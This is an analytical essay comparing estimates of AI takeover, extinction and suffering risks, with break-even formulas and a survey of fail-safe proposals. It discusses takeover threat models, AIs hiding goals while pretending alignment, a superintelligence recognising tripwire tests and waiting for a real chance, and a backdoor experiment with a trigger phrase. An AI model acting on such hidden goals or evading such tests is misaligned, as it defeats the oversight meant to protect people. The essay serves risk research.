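Greenblatt derives the 25 per cent for industrial expansion from the chance that an AI would keep people alive. He thinks an AI is 85 per cent likely to have at least a slight motive to do so, and that such a motive would fail about 20 per cent of the time, for instance because the AI is in a race. That gives people a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 per cent chance of surviving industrial expansion. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the failure rate to about 15 per cent and raises the chance of survival to 72 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent risk falls to about 25 per cent because some AIs may not want to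 expand quickly.

Adding the chances of extinction gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Strictly, the last 5 per cent applies only if industry has not already killed everyone, but this lowers the total by less than one point. For expected deaths, he assumes that about 35 per cent of people die when humanity survives, so the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

His other figures roughly reproduce the 35 per cent. Apart from extinction, industrial expansion kills an expected 14 per cent of people, or 16 per cent in the cases where it leaves survivors. The same adjustment gives 21 per cent for the takeover itself. If motives to kill add another 3 per cent and the three causes are independent, the share of people who survive all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 0.64, so 36 per cent die.

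These estimates are conditional on a takeover. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combined with Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction given a takeover, this implies about a 9 per cent chance of extinction.

#### Two dissenting views

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. A commenter on Greenblatt's post would not go above 10 to 15 per cent for an AI caring about people even slightly, and gave only 1 per cent to preferences picked up in training. The commenter reasoned that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too. If some goal about humans did survive, the commenter expected the AI to satisfy it with crude simulated people who praise it constantly.

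Replacing 85 per cent with 15 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation gives 0.15 × 0.8 = 12 per cent. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of people 88 per cent of the time, compared with the 32 per cent he had before his later adjustments. If extinction still made up three fifths of these cases, the probability of extinction from this cause alone would be about 53 per cent.

Levin, another writer on AI risk, responded in 2026 that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin argues that people would resist if the oceans were boiling, so an AI would have to defeat them before it could kill billions, and little would then protect the survivors. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few accidents kill an intermediate share.

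Levin gives a 29 per cent chance to either extinction or a tiny number of people surviving in zoo-like conditions, 8 per cent to an AI killing between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity, and 63 per cent to it killing less than 1 per cent. If we treat the first two outcomes as takeovers and assume that half of humanity dies in the second, expected deaths given a takeover are (29 + 4)/37 = 89 per cent, which matches Levin's figure. An estimate of suffering, however, would depend heavily on how much of the 29 per cent is extinction and how much is survival in zoo-like conditions.

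#### What counts as a death

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters them without their informed consent in a way they would consider at least as bad as death. He also counts people whom the AI uploads against their will, unless they would accept this on reflection. By these definitions, an AI that scanned everyone's brain and tormented the copies would have caused human extinction.

He adds that living people could meet fates as bad as death, or worse, that are not deaths. For example, a prisoner whom an AI tortures without altering or uploading would presumably count as a survivor. The estimate excludes simulated people whom an AI creates later and who do not derive from anyone now alive. Some of the worst outcomes are therefore in the 50 per cent, some in the other 50 per cent, and some in neither, so the estimate gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for suffering.

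"Worse than death" can also describe conditions much milder than torture. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom considered it worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. Even a separate estimate for fates worse than death would therefore not measure how likely torment is.

The closest figure to a suffering estimate in Greenblatt's post is the 8 per cent he gives for motives to kill. It covers AIs that want something from people that amounts to killing them, including AIs that carry out threats. He also says goals left over from training could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than one designed for suffering. He doesn't say how much of the 8 per cent belongs to any of these cases.

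### Wider estimates and surveys

In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 percentage points. By his estimates, most humans would therefore die in half of takeovers, which is close to Greenblatt's result. Another researcher in the same discussion also thought that many people would live fairly reasonable lives in about half of takeovers.

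Christiano's broadest estimate is a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This comprises 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for most people dying in other ways, and 15 per cent for everything else, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. One reader asked him for the probability of an s-risk, and another asked how the futures without mass death divide between something like Orwell's *1984* and torture at maximum efficiency. His list gives no separate probabilities for these outcomes, and an s-risk could fall under the 15 per cent or follow a takeover.

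#### What surveys ask

Surveys have the same limitation. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, with a range from 5 to 95 per cent. Most of them work on these risks because they already think them serious, so the sample is not neutral.

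Several respondents pointed out that disempowerment need not be a catastrophe. One put extinction below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment much more likely. The median therefore covers futures in which people live well under the rule of AIs, are all dead, or are tormented. The organizers asked whether digital sentience deserved more of the field's resources, but not how likely digital minds were to suffer.

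The largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023, included a question about how good or bad the long-term effects of human-level AI would be. The worst option was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, so respondents who expected mass torment would have chosen the same answer as those who expected a quick death. The median estimates of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment were 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

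Forecasting contests have concentrated on deaths. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2.13 per cent. The organizers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, so an AI that killed everyone except 4,000 experimental subjects would count as having caused extinction, regardless of how it treated them.

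The forecasters also disagreed widely. Excluding the seven participants who answered zero and the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

### Estimates of suffering itself

There are two published estimates of suffering outcomes specifically, both informal. Dawn Drescher gives the broader one in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, a post written after the release of GPT-4. Drescher puts the chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after the first superintelligence at 0.1 to 10 per cent, and considers extinction "somewhat more likely".

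The estimate starts from a 90 per cent chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several AIs become powerful at about the same time. Drescher thinks s-risks are 1 to 10 per cent as likely as such a takeoff, because a single failure of coordination could start a war, and an AI with 1 per cent of the others' power might be enough to cause one. Multiplying the two gives a probability of s-risks of 0.9 to 9 per cent. The post gives a much lower minimum, 0.1 per cent, without explaining the difference. In an answer below the post, Drescher calls the one-in-ten ratio a "wild guess".

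This method counts only suffering that results from conflict. A single victorious AI that used suffering workers, or wanted minds to suffer, would add to the total. But AIs could fight a war without creating any minds to torment, so the 1 to 10 per cent has to cover both the chance of a war and the chance that someone uses suffering in it. The 90 per cent was based partly on how slowly AI seemed to be advancing from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Drescher expected to revise it if progress suddenly sped up.

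#### Where one in 30,000 comes from

The other figure is Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of a sign flip, which matters because of Tomasik's argument about concern for suffering. It comes from a comment thread, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. Someone who had read about OpenAI's reward-sign bug asked whether the same mistake in a much more capable AI could lead to an outcome worse than death.

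One commenter answered that the developers would turn the system off, as OpenAI had done, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. Kokotajlo replied that this had lowered his probability by about a factor of ten. When the commenter asked for his original estimate, he said he hadn't had a specific number in mind but would probably have said 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Dividing by ten gives 1 in 30,000, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000.

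The commenter's own figure was a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. This is a different event, because the estimate assumes the sign has already flipped and counts deaths instead of torment. The commenter would have gone lower if not for a general distrust of very small probabilities. Kokotajlo had a more concrete reason for not going lower, since a sign error had already happened once in an important system at a major AI company.

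The commenter thought a sign error would be more dangerous if developers inserted a goal written as code into an AI that already understood the world, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Language models fall between the two cases. They learn a great deal about the world before developers train them to behave in particular ways, but that training does not give them a goal to follow literally. The disagreement is therefore partly about how future AIs will be built. The 1 in 30,000 figure is a guess about one kind of accident and leaves out threats, suffering workers, experiments and spite.

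### Rankings without numbers

In his 2017 talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Max Daniel argued that s-risks are at least not much less likely than extinction from superintelligent AI, though he gave no probability for either. He thought s-risks seem absurd mainly because nothing like them has happened, and psychologists have found that people underestimate the probability of events they can't easily picture.

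Daniel thinks anyone who already worries about a paperclip maximizer needs only a few more assumptions to worry about s-risks, such as that the AI would run sentient simulations or build workers that suffer. The AI could do this without sadism or hatred, and so could people who create digital minds that suffer but have no way of telling anyone.

But even a few assumptions can lower a probability a lot. In the earlier example, two conditions with a one in ten chance each left only a 1 per cent chance that an indifferent AI would cause astronomical suffering. Daniel's ranking could still be right if such conditions are nearly certain to hold, or if other routes to s-risks make up the difference.

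#### Comparable to extinction, or much less likely

In the same year, Sotala and Gloor similarly described s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. In its 2023 beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk instead considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. This looks like a reversal, especially since Sotala and Gloor were writing for the same organization under its earlier name, the Foundational Research Institute.

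Much of the difference comes from which outcomes each estimate includes. Sotala and Gloor include futures with vast populations in which only a small fraction suffer terribly, and futures in which no AI takes over. The Romans enjoyed the cruelty of gladiator fights, and players of today's computer games routinely kill thousands of characters. If a future civilization made such characters sentient, its games could cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk without a misaligned AI.

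They argue for taking such futures seriously partly because of what they call the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that many things have to go right for a complicated undertaking to succeed, while one failure may be enough to ruin it. If competition pushes civilization in more or less random directions, most changes will probably be bad for what humans value. They also cite research showing that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. On the other side, they note that people in slums report being more satisfied with their lives than outsiders would expect.

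The Center's statement is only about the *worst* s-risks. The Center gives two general reasons to think s-risks are improbable. There is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The second reason is a version of the waste argument's first premise. This reason counts most strongly against futures that someone deliberately fills with suffering, and much less against those in which a small share of minds suffers as a by-product.

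Both rankings could be true. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, an 8 per cent chance of a vast and mostly happy future that contains more suffering than Earth's whole history, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a vast future consisting mostly of suffering. Compared with extinction, s-risks in the broad sense would then be almost as likely, and the worst ones a hundred times less likely.

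Researchers at the Center have also changed their definition of an s-risk over the years, partly because a galaxy-wide utopia where people sometimes had headaches might have counted under the older one. Such a future would be quite likely if humanity settled space at all, so the definition alone could move the probability of an s-risk from very high to very low. The researchers may also have become more optimistic between 2017 and 2023, which could explain part of the difference.

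### The estimates side by side

An unconditional estimate is one that does not assume a takeover or any other event has already happened.

| Source | Outcome counted | Condition | Estimate | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher | S-risk up to shortly after superintelligence | Unconditional | 0.1–10% | About 2023 | Guessed share of multipolar takeoffs |
| Kokotajlo | Catastrophe worse than extinction, from a sign error | Unconditional | 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten | About 2020 | Intuition, revised after one argument |
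| Commenter replying to Kokotajlo | AI kills everyone before anyone notices | Given a reversed goal in training | Under 1 in a million | About 2020 | Intuition |
| Sotala and Gloor | S-risks in the broad sense | Unconditional | Comparable to extinction | 2017 | Survey of possible routes |
| Daniel | S-risks | Unconditional | Not much less likely than extinction from AI | 2017 | Survey of possible routes |
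| Center on Long-Term Risk | The worst s-risks | Unconditional | Much less likely than extinction | 2023 | Argument from evidence and incentives |
| Redwood Research | Extinction, including some fates worse than death | Given takeover | 25% | 2025 | Sum over three causes |
| Redwood Research | Share of people who die, on the same definition | Given takeover | 50% | 2025 | Sum over three causes |
| Levin | Share of people who die | Given takeover | 89% | 2026 | Judgement about three ranges of deaths |
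| Levin | Extinction, or a few people left in captivity | Unconditional | 29% | 2026 | Judgement |
| Christiano | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Unconditional | 20% | 2023 | Judgement |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Unconditional | 46% | 2023 | Sum of three judgements |
| 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Unconditional | Median 25% | 2026 | Survey |
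| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Unconditional | Medians 5–10% | 2023 | Survey |
| Tournament participants | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Unconditional | From one in a million to 37% | 2022 | Forecasting contest |

### Why there are so few numbers

Forecasters prefer questions that can be settled, such as whether an AI will pass a certain test by a certain date. Nobody knows how to check whether a digital mind is suffering, so a forecast about the suffering of a trillion digital minds could remain unresolved even after the event. The field is also small, and Drescher guessed that about a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment. One reader of Drescher's post said that fear of the subject kept them away, and it may keep others away too.

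The way the field began may also bias its estimates. According to one of the early researchers, they took up s-risks because of how bad they would be, not because they seemed likely, and then looked for ways they could happen. The same researcher warns that people who search for routes to a terrible outcome will find some and may overestimate how likely they are. Researchers who saw no reason to look would be less likely to publish an estimate, and theirs might well be lower.

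#### How much weight they can bear

Christiano says that his probabilities change from day to day, and that he might give the same outcome 50 per cent on one day and 33 or 66 per cent on another. He says readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and he had thought about most of them only in passing. Greenblatt calls his own post "pretty low-effort notes". Both are unusually careful people, and they were estimating deaths, which are much easier to define than suffering.

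The direct estimates of suffering are even weaker. Drescher's and Kokotajlo's ranges each span a factor of a hundred. Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's figures imply a 9 per cent chance of extinction. Compared with that figure, Drescher's range means s-risks could be anything from a ninetieth as likely as extinction to slightly more likely. The true uncertainty is larger, because the comparison combines different people's opinions about different periods.

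Greenblatt's method is more useful than his totals, because anyone who disagrees with one input can change it and recalculate, as with the commenter's 15 per cent. An estimate of s-risks could work the same way, with separate probabilities for a takeover, for digital minds being able to suffer, and for an AI having a use for minds that suffer. Evidence about AI development could improve the first estimate and perhaps the third. The second depends on whether digital minds can be conscious, a dispute that no survey of AI researchers could settle.

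## How the argument bears on comparing suffering with extinction

If the argument that suffering wastes resources were sound, it would greatly reduce one part of an estimate of s-risks, the chance of torment for its own sake or on a whim, because few goals would call for it. Gloor thought an uncontrolled AI's goals were unlikely to concern sentient beings directly unless its design copied the brain, though language models may be another exception.

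The argument would limit the use of suffering as a means without ruling it out. An efficient agent would cause only as much suffering as its task required, but some tasks are very large. For example, a threat may have to be enormous to influence an agent that controls a galaxy.

Suffering as a by-product would remain almost untouched, so a sound waste argument would leave much of what worried Gloor in place.

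### The break-even point

Let p_E be the probability of extinction and p_S the probability of some suffering outcome. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and the suffering outcome as a loss of k, the expected losses are p_E and k·p_S. They are equal when

k = p_E / p_S.

Suppose that, after a takeover, extinction has a 25 per cent chance and the suffering outcome a 0.1 per cent chance. The first figure is Redwood Research's estimate and the second is invented. Then k is 250, so anyone who thinks the suffering outcome is more than 250 times as bad as extinction should consider it the greater risk.

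To see how much the waste argument matters, suppose the 0.1 per cent consists of 0.04 for torment as an end or on a whim, 0.02 for suffering as a means and 0.04 for suffering as a by-product. If the argument removes nine tenths of the first part, 0.064 per cent remains, and the break-even k rises from 250 to about 390.

How we define the outcome matters far more. If we count every vast future in which a small share of minds suffers, p_S might be 8 per cent and k falls to about 3, whereas k rises to 7,500 if we count only sign errors, at one in 30,000. But the broader definition also includes milder outcomes. Many people would much prefer a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones to extinction, so its true k would be below 1. The formula is useful only if the probability and the badness refer to the same outcome.

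Extinction and suffering can also overlap, because an AI could kill everyone and then run workers that suffer. We should count that case once, as a suffering outcome whose k includes the loss of humanity.

### How moral views set k

Let G be how much better a good future is than an empty one, and S how much worse the suffering outcome is than an empty one. Extinction loses G, and the suffering outcome loses G + S, so

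k = (G + S) / G = 1 + S/G.

The table applies this to two suffering outcomes, assuming a good future would contain 10²⁸ happy lives. In the first, there are 10²⁸ miserable lives instead. In the second, an indifferent AI devotes a trillionth of its resources to workers that suffer, which gives 10¹⁶ miserable lives and no happy ones.

| Moral view | k for 10²⁸ miserable lives | k for 10¹⁶ miserable lives |
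|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian: happiness and suffering count equally | 2 | Barely above 1 |
| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness | 1,001 | Barely above 1 |
| Only existing people's lives and new misery count | About 10¹⁸ | About 1.25 million |
| Only suffering counts | No limit | No limit |
| Rights-based | No single number | No single number |

The second column shows where the waste argument has most force. If an AI uses only a trillionth of its resources on minds that suffer, a classical utilitarian would judge the outcome barely worse than extinction, which already prevents all the happy lives that could have followed. This holds even if suffering counts a thousand times as much. On these views, a sound waste argument is nearly enough to show that extinction is the greater worry, unless the AI has a satiable goal and devotes most of its resources to precautions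 that involve suffering.

#### Person-affecting views

The third row reflects views on which improving people's lives matters but creating new happy people does not. Sotala and Gloor give the example of choosing between helping a million people in pain and creating ten million new happy people. On these views, we should help the million, and extinction loses only the eight billion lives now under way. In the table, one miserable life counts as just as bad as one of those lives is good.

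This row also assumes the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On a person-affecting view without the Asymmetry, new minds would not count, and k would depend only on how torment compares with death for people alive today.

Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how hard it is to make this neutrality precise. If adding a person with a good life and adding one with an excellent life are both neutral, the two resulting worlds are equally good, because each is exactly as good as the world without the extra person. Yet the excellent life is plainly better. Some versions avoid this problem by holding that a new life is neutral if it contains no suffering at all and bad otherwise, which most people find hard to accept.

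#### Suffering-focused and rights-based views

On the strictest suffering-focused view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering of those who die or grieve, so G is zero and the formula breaks down. Milder views put a very high weight on the worst suffering, for instance because they hold that no amount of happiness could make up for torture. Prioritarians give more weight to helping people who are worse off, so they may also set k high without denying that happy lives are valuable.

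Rights-based theories give a different reason to oppose s-risks. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a mind in enormous pain with no way to escape has lost any meaningful autonomy. Such a theory might forbid imposing certain risks on other beings instead of adding up losses. Killing everyone would also violate their rights, so the theory rules out both outcomes but provides no way to weigh a chance of one against a chance of the other.

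#### What extinction loses

Classical utilitarians may not count human extinction as a loss of G if happy AIs replace us. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks this implication. It describes a proposal to give 99.99 per cent of resources to AIs capable of great happiness and 0.01 per cent to humans, and argues that people who hold such views might accept some risk of human extinction to secure the AIs' share. The essay instead supports weighting each being's welfare by how closely we are connected to it. Human extinction would then count for more, but the suffering of distant digital minds would count for less, so k would fall.

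#### Uncertainty between views

Averaging k across moral views does not work, because the result depends on which outcome serves as the unit. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent credence to the classical utilitarian row and 10 per cent to the person-affecting one, and considers the future with 10²⁸ miserable lives. If extinction is given a badness of 1 on both views, the average k is about 10¹⁷. If the miserable future is given a badness of 1 instead, extinction has a badness of 0.5 on the first view and almost nothing on the second. The average is then 0.45, which makes k about 2.2.

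The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests looking for actions that are good on most plausible moral views, and preventing severe suffering is good on nearly all of them. Others argue that moral uncertainty is a reason to prevent extinction, because survivors could think about ethics for longer and act on their conclusions. The Center replies that in futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values have usually already lost control. Preventing extinction preserves the option to decide later only if humanity also stays in control.

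### Small probabilities of vast harms

If k is 10¹⁸, even a one in a million billion chance of the suffering outcome matters four thousand times as much as a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets tiny chances of huge outcomes override everything else.

One objection is that nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻²⁰, though the choice between them changes the result by a factor of 100,000. Another is that for each unlikely story in which an action prevents vast suffering, there may be an equally unlikely one in which the same action causes it. The Center discusses a related problem called cluelessness. It proposes looking for conditions that could begin soon and then last, such as the rule of an AI that protects its own goals from change. We would then only have to predict which condition our actions make more likely, although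 we might still misjudge which condition is worse.

We could also ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, but this could exclude many small risks that add up to a large one. If there are 10,000 separate routes to an s-risk, each with a chance of one in ten million, we would ignore all of them even though their combined chance is about one in a thousand. A limit on k avoids this problem, but it implies that once enough minds are suffering, further suffering hardly matters. The Center notes that many people accept diminishing returns for happy lives but reject them for miserable ones.

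These objections are all weak when the probability is 0.1 per cent, since engineers design dams to withstand less likely floods. It is also hard to justify a very low probability from uncertainty alone. Someone who thinks the chance of an s-risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should act as if it were about 0.5 per cent. To get well below that, they need a reason to be confident in the lower figure. A sound waste argument would provide one for torment as an end, but not for suffering workers.

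### When reducing one risk raises the other

The break-even formula compares the sizes of two risks, but someone choosing what to work on needs to know how far each would change. If an action lowers the probability of extinction by a and raises that of the suffering outcome by b, it does more good than harm when

a > k·b.

For example, partial progress on alignment might lower the chance of extinction from 25 to 20 per cent, while near misses raise the chance of the suffering outcome from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent. The research is then worthwhile if k is below about 167. But alignment research need not raise the chance of suffering. Tomasik's curve suggests that near misses may become more likely at first and then less likely as alignment improves, and alignment also prevents some of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause.

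The Center considers alignment research too mixed in its effects to be a reliable way to reduce s-risks. It worries about near misses, and also that better control over AI would help a cruel person who got hold of an AI system. It prefers research on how AIs can avoid destructive conflicts, which wouldn't require solving alignment first.

#### AI aligned with present values

Even complete success at alignment might not prevent mass suffering. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), by jonleighton and david-veldran, divides the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI that is misaligned, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, and focuses mainly on the third. An AI that faithfully adopted today's values might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to other planets, or create digital minds that suffer, and then prevent anyone from changing course.

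The waste argument does little to rule out suffering here, because such an AI would give people what they want, and some people want meat from real animals. Gloor imagined an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, each person could have two and a half. If one person in a million used theirs for cruelty, their combined share would be 20,000 galaxies. By comparison, if an indifferent AI used a trillionth of the same resources on workers that suffer, that would be only a fiftieth of one galaxy.

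The paper recommends that developers and governments assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep humans in responsible control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* similarly argues that suffering has received little attention compared with security, fairness and existential risk. But the first category in the blind spot paper includes unemployment and workplace surveillance as well as repression and bioweapons. These harms are serious, but most are far smaller than an s-risk, so a single value of p_S or k can't apply to the whole list.

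People's values may also improve, and an AI aligned with their considered judgement might treat animals much better than we do. Gloor guessed that an AI devoted to creating happiness could avoid most of the suffering its projects would cause by creating perhaps 15 per cent less happiness, or even less of a reduction than that. Whether it would do so depends on how much its makers cared about preventing suffering.

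#### Keeping people alive under an indifferent AI

Persuading an indifferent AI to spare people replaces some deaths with lives under its control. If a fraction f of those lives would be k times as bad as death, and the rest would be fine, sparing people is better when f is below 1/k. That means fewer than one bad life in ten if k is 10, and fewer than one in 250 if k is 250. The enormous values in the table don't apply here because they come from minds made later, while this choice concerns people alive now.

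If the waste argument is sound, f is smaller, because an AI with no use for captives' pain would have no reason to torture them. It might still leave them cold, hungry or confined, so the result depends on whether it has any reason to treat them well.

#### Delaying failure

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare developing AI to climbing a mountain. If a climber is bound to fall, equipment that lets her get higher only makes the fall worse. Safety measures might similarly delay a failure until AI is powerful enough to do much more damage. But the capability-gap argument suggests that a later failure would be less likely to cause suffering, because a more capable AI would have less need of people.

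Both could be right. Suppose an early failure brings a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.4 per cent chance of the suffering outcome, while a late one brings 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The early failure is better if

0.1 + 0.004k < 0.5 + 0.001k,

or when k is below about 133. If the delay also gives people a 30 per cent chance of avoiding failure altogether, the early failure is better only when k is below about 76. The climbing analogy is much weaker if the climber might reach the top.

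### Failing safely

Gloor proposed measures that would reduce suffering if control of an AI failed. He reasoned that a very good future requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, describe those values well, and avoid many other errors. If each of these four things had an even chance, all four would go right only about 6 per cent of the time. Avoiding the worst outcomes might require much less to go right.

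His proposals included:

- Backup goals: if an AI's main goal fails certain safety checks, a simpler and less ambitious goal takes over.
- Dummy goals: researchers test early AIs on goals that are easy to program and interesting to study, and that would lead to a tolerable outcome if an AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.
- Differential progress: researchers first solve the problems that would cause the worst near misses.
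- Safety where it is most needed: researchers concentrate on the kinds of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering.

Gloor gave reinforcement learning as his example of the last, because an AI that pursues only its own reward may behave like the paperclip protector. He warned that safety work on a dangerous type of AI must not speed up its development.

Backup goals depend on safety checks that people with different values can agree on and that trigger at the right time. Gloor thought backup goals would be easiest to introduce among people who already worry about safety, since careless developers have little reason to install them. Dummy goals were meant partly for less cautious developers, who might adopt them for convenience alone.

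*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* calls a failure "benign" if it at least avoids vast amounts of suffering. By that standard, an AI that kills everyone painlessly and then makes paperclips without creating any minds has failed benignly. Someone with a k of 2 would see little point in working to make failures benign unless this took almost no effort away from preventing extinction.

Another proposal is a tripwire, which destroys an AI if it does something forbidden. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests offering an AI an apparent chance to gain a lot by causing vast suffering, or to gain power by extortion. An AI that tried to take it would be exposed before it could do either for real. But a superintelligence might recognize the test and wait for a real chance.

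#### Changing an AI that remains misaligned

*Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) gives several reasons why developers might be able to influence a misaligned AI's goals even if they can't align it. An AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals needs some hidden goal, but which one it has may not affect its performance in training. Some goals are also compatible, so an AI that wants paperclips could make red ones to please someone who likes red things.

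In an early experiment, Stastny gave a language model a hidden habit of meowing in capital letters whenever a certain phrase appeared. Further training without the phrase taught it to answer in lowercase. In one version of the test, the model kept meowing at the phrase, but about half of the meows were now in lowercase. This shows that training can change hidden behaviour without removing it, though removing spite from a superintelligence would be much harder than changing capital letters to lowercase. Stastny thinks spiteful and sadistic goals are worth preventing, but is very uncertain which other traits would make a misaligned AI better.

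#### A fallback goal of reducing suffering

The most obvious backup goal would be to reduce suffering, but that goal would give other agents a reason to threaten to cause it. Sotala and Gloor mention that some civilizations might deliberately create suffering to extort agents that want to prevent it.

Suppose an indifferent AI would cause 1 unit of suffering and an AI with the backup goal only 0.1, but a threat carried out against the second AI would add 100. The backup goal then reduces expected suffering only if the chance of someone carrying out such a threat is below 0.9 per cent. An AI with no rivals would probably meet that condition, but one that shared power with several others might not.

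The backup goal could also cause extinction. The blind spot paper lists the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of misaligned AI, and killing everyone painlessly would reliably end suffering. A backup goal of shutting down avoids both problems, since an AI that has switched itself off can't be extorted and has no reason to kill anyone. But it leaves the future to whichever AIs are still running.

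Developers could instead set a floor below which the AI no longer cares how much worse things get. If accidents and indifference could cause at most 1,000 units of suffering, developers could set the floor there, and a threat of a million units would influence the AI no more than a threat of 1,000. But if suffering did reach 1,000 units, the AI would do nothing to stop it from reaching a million.
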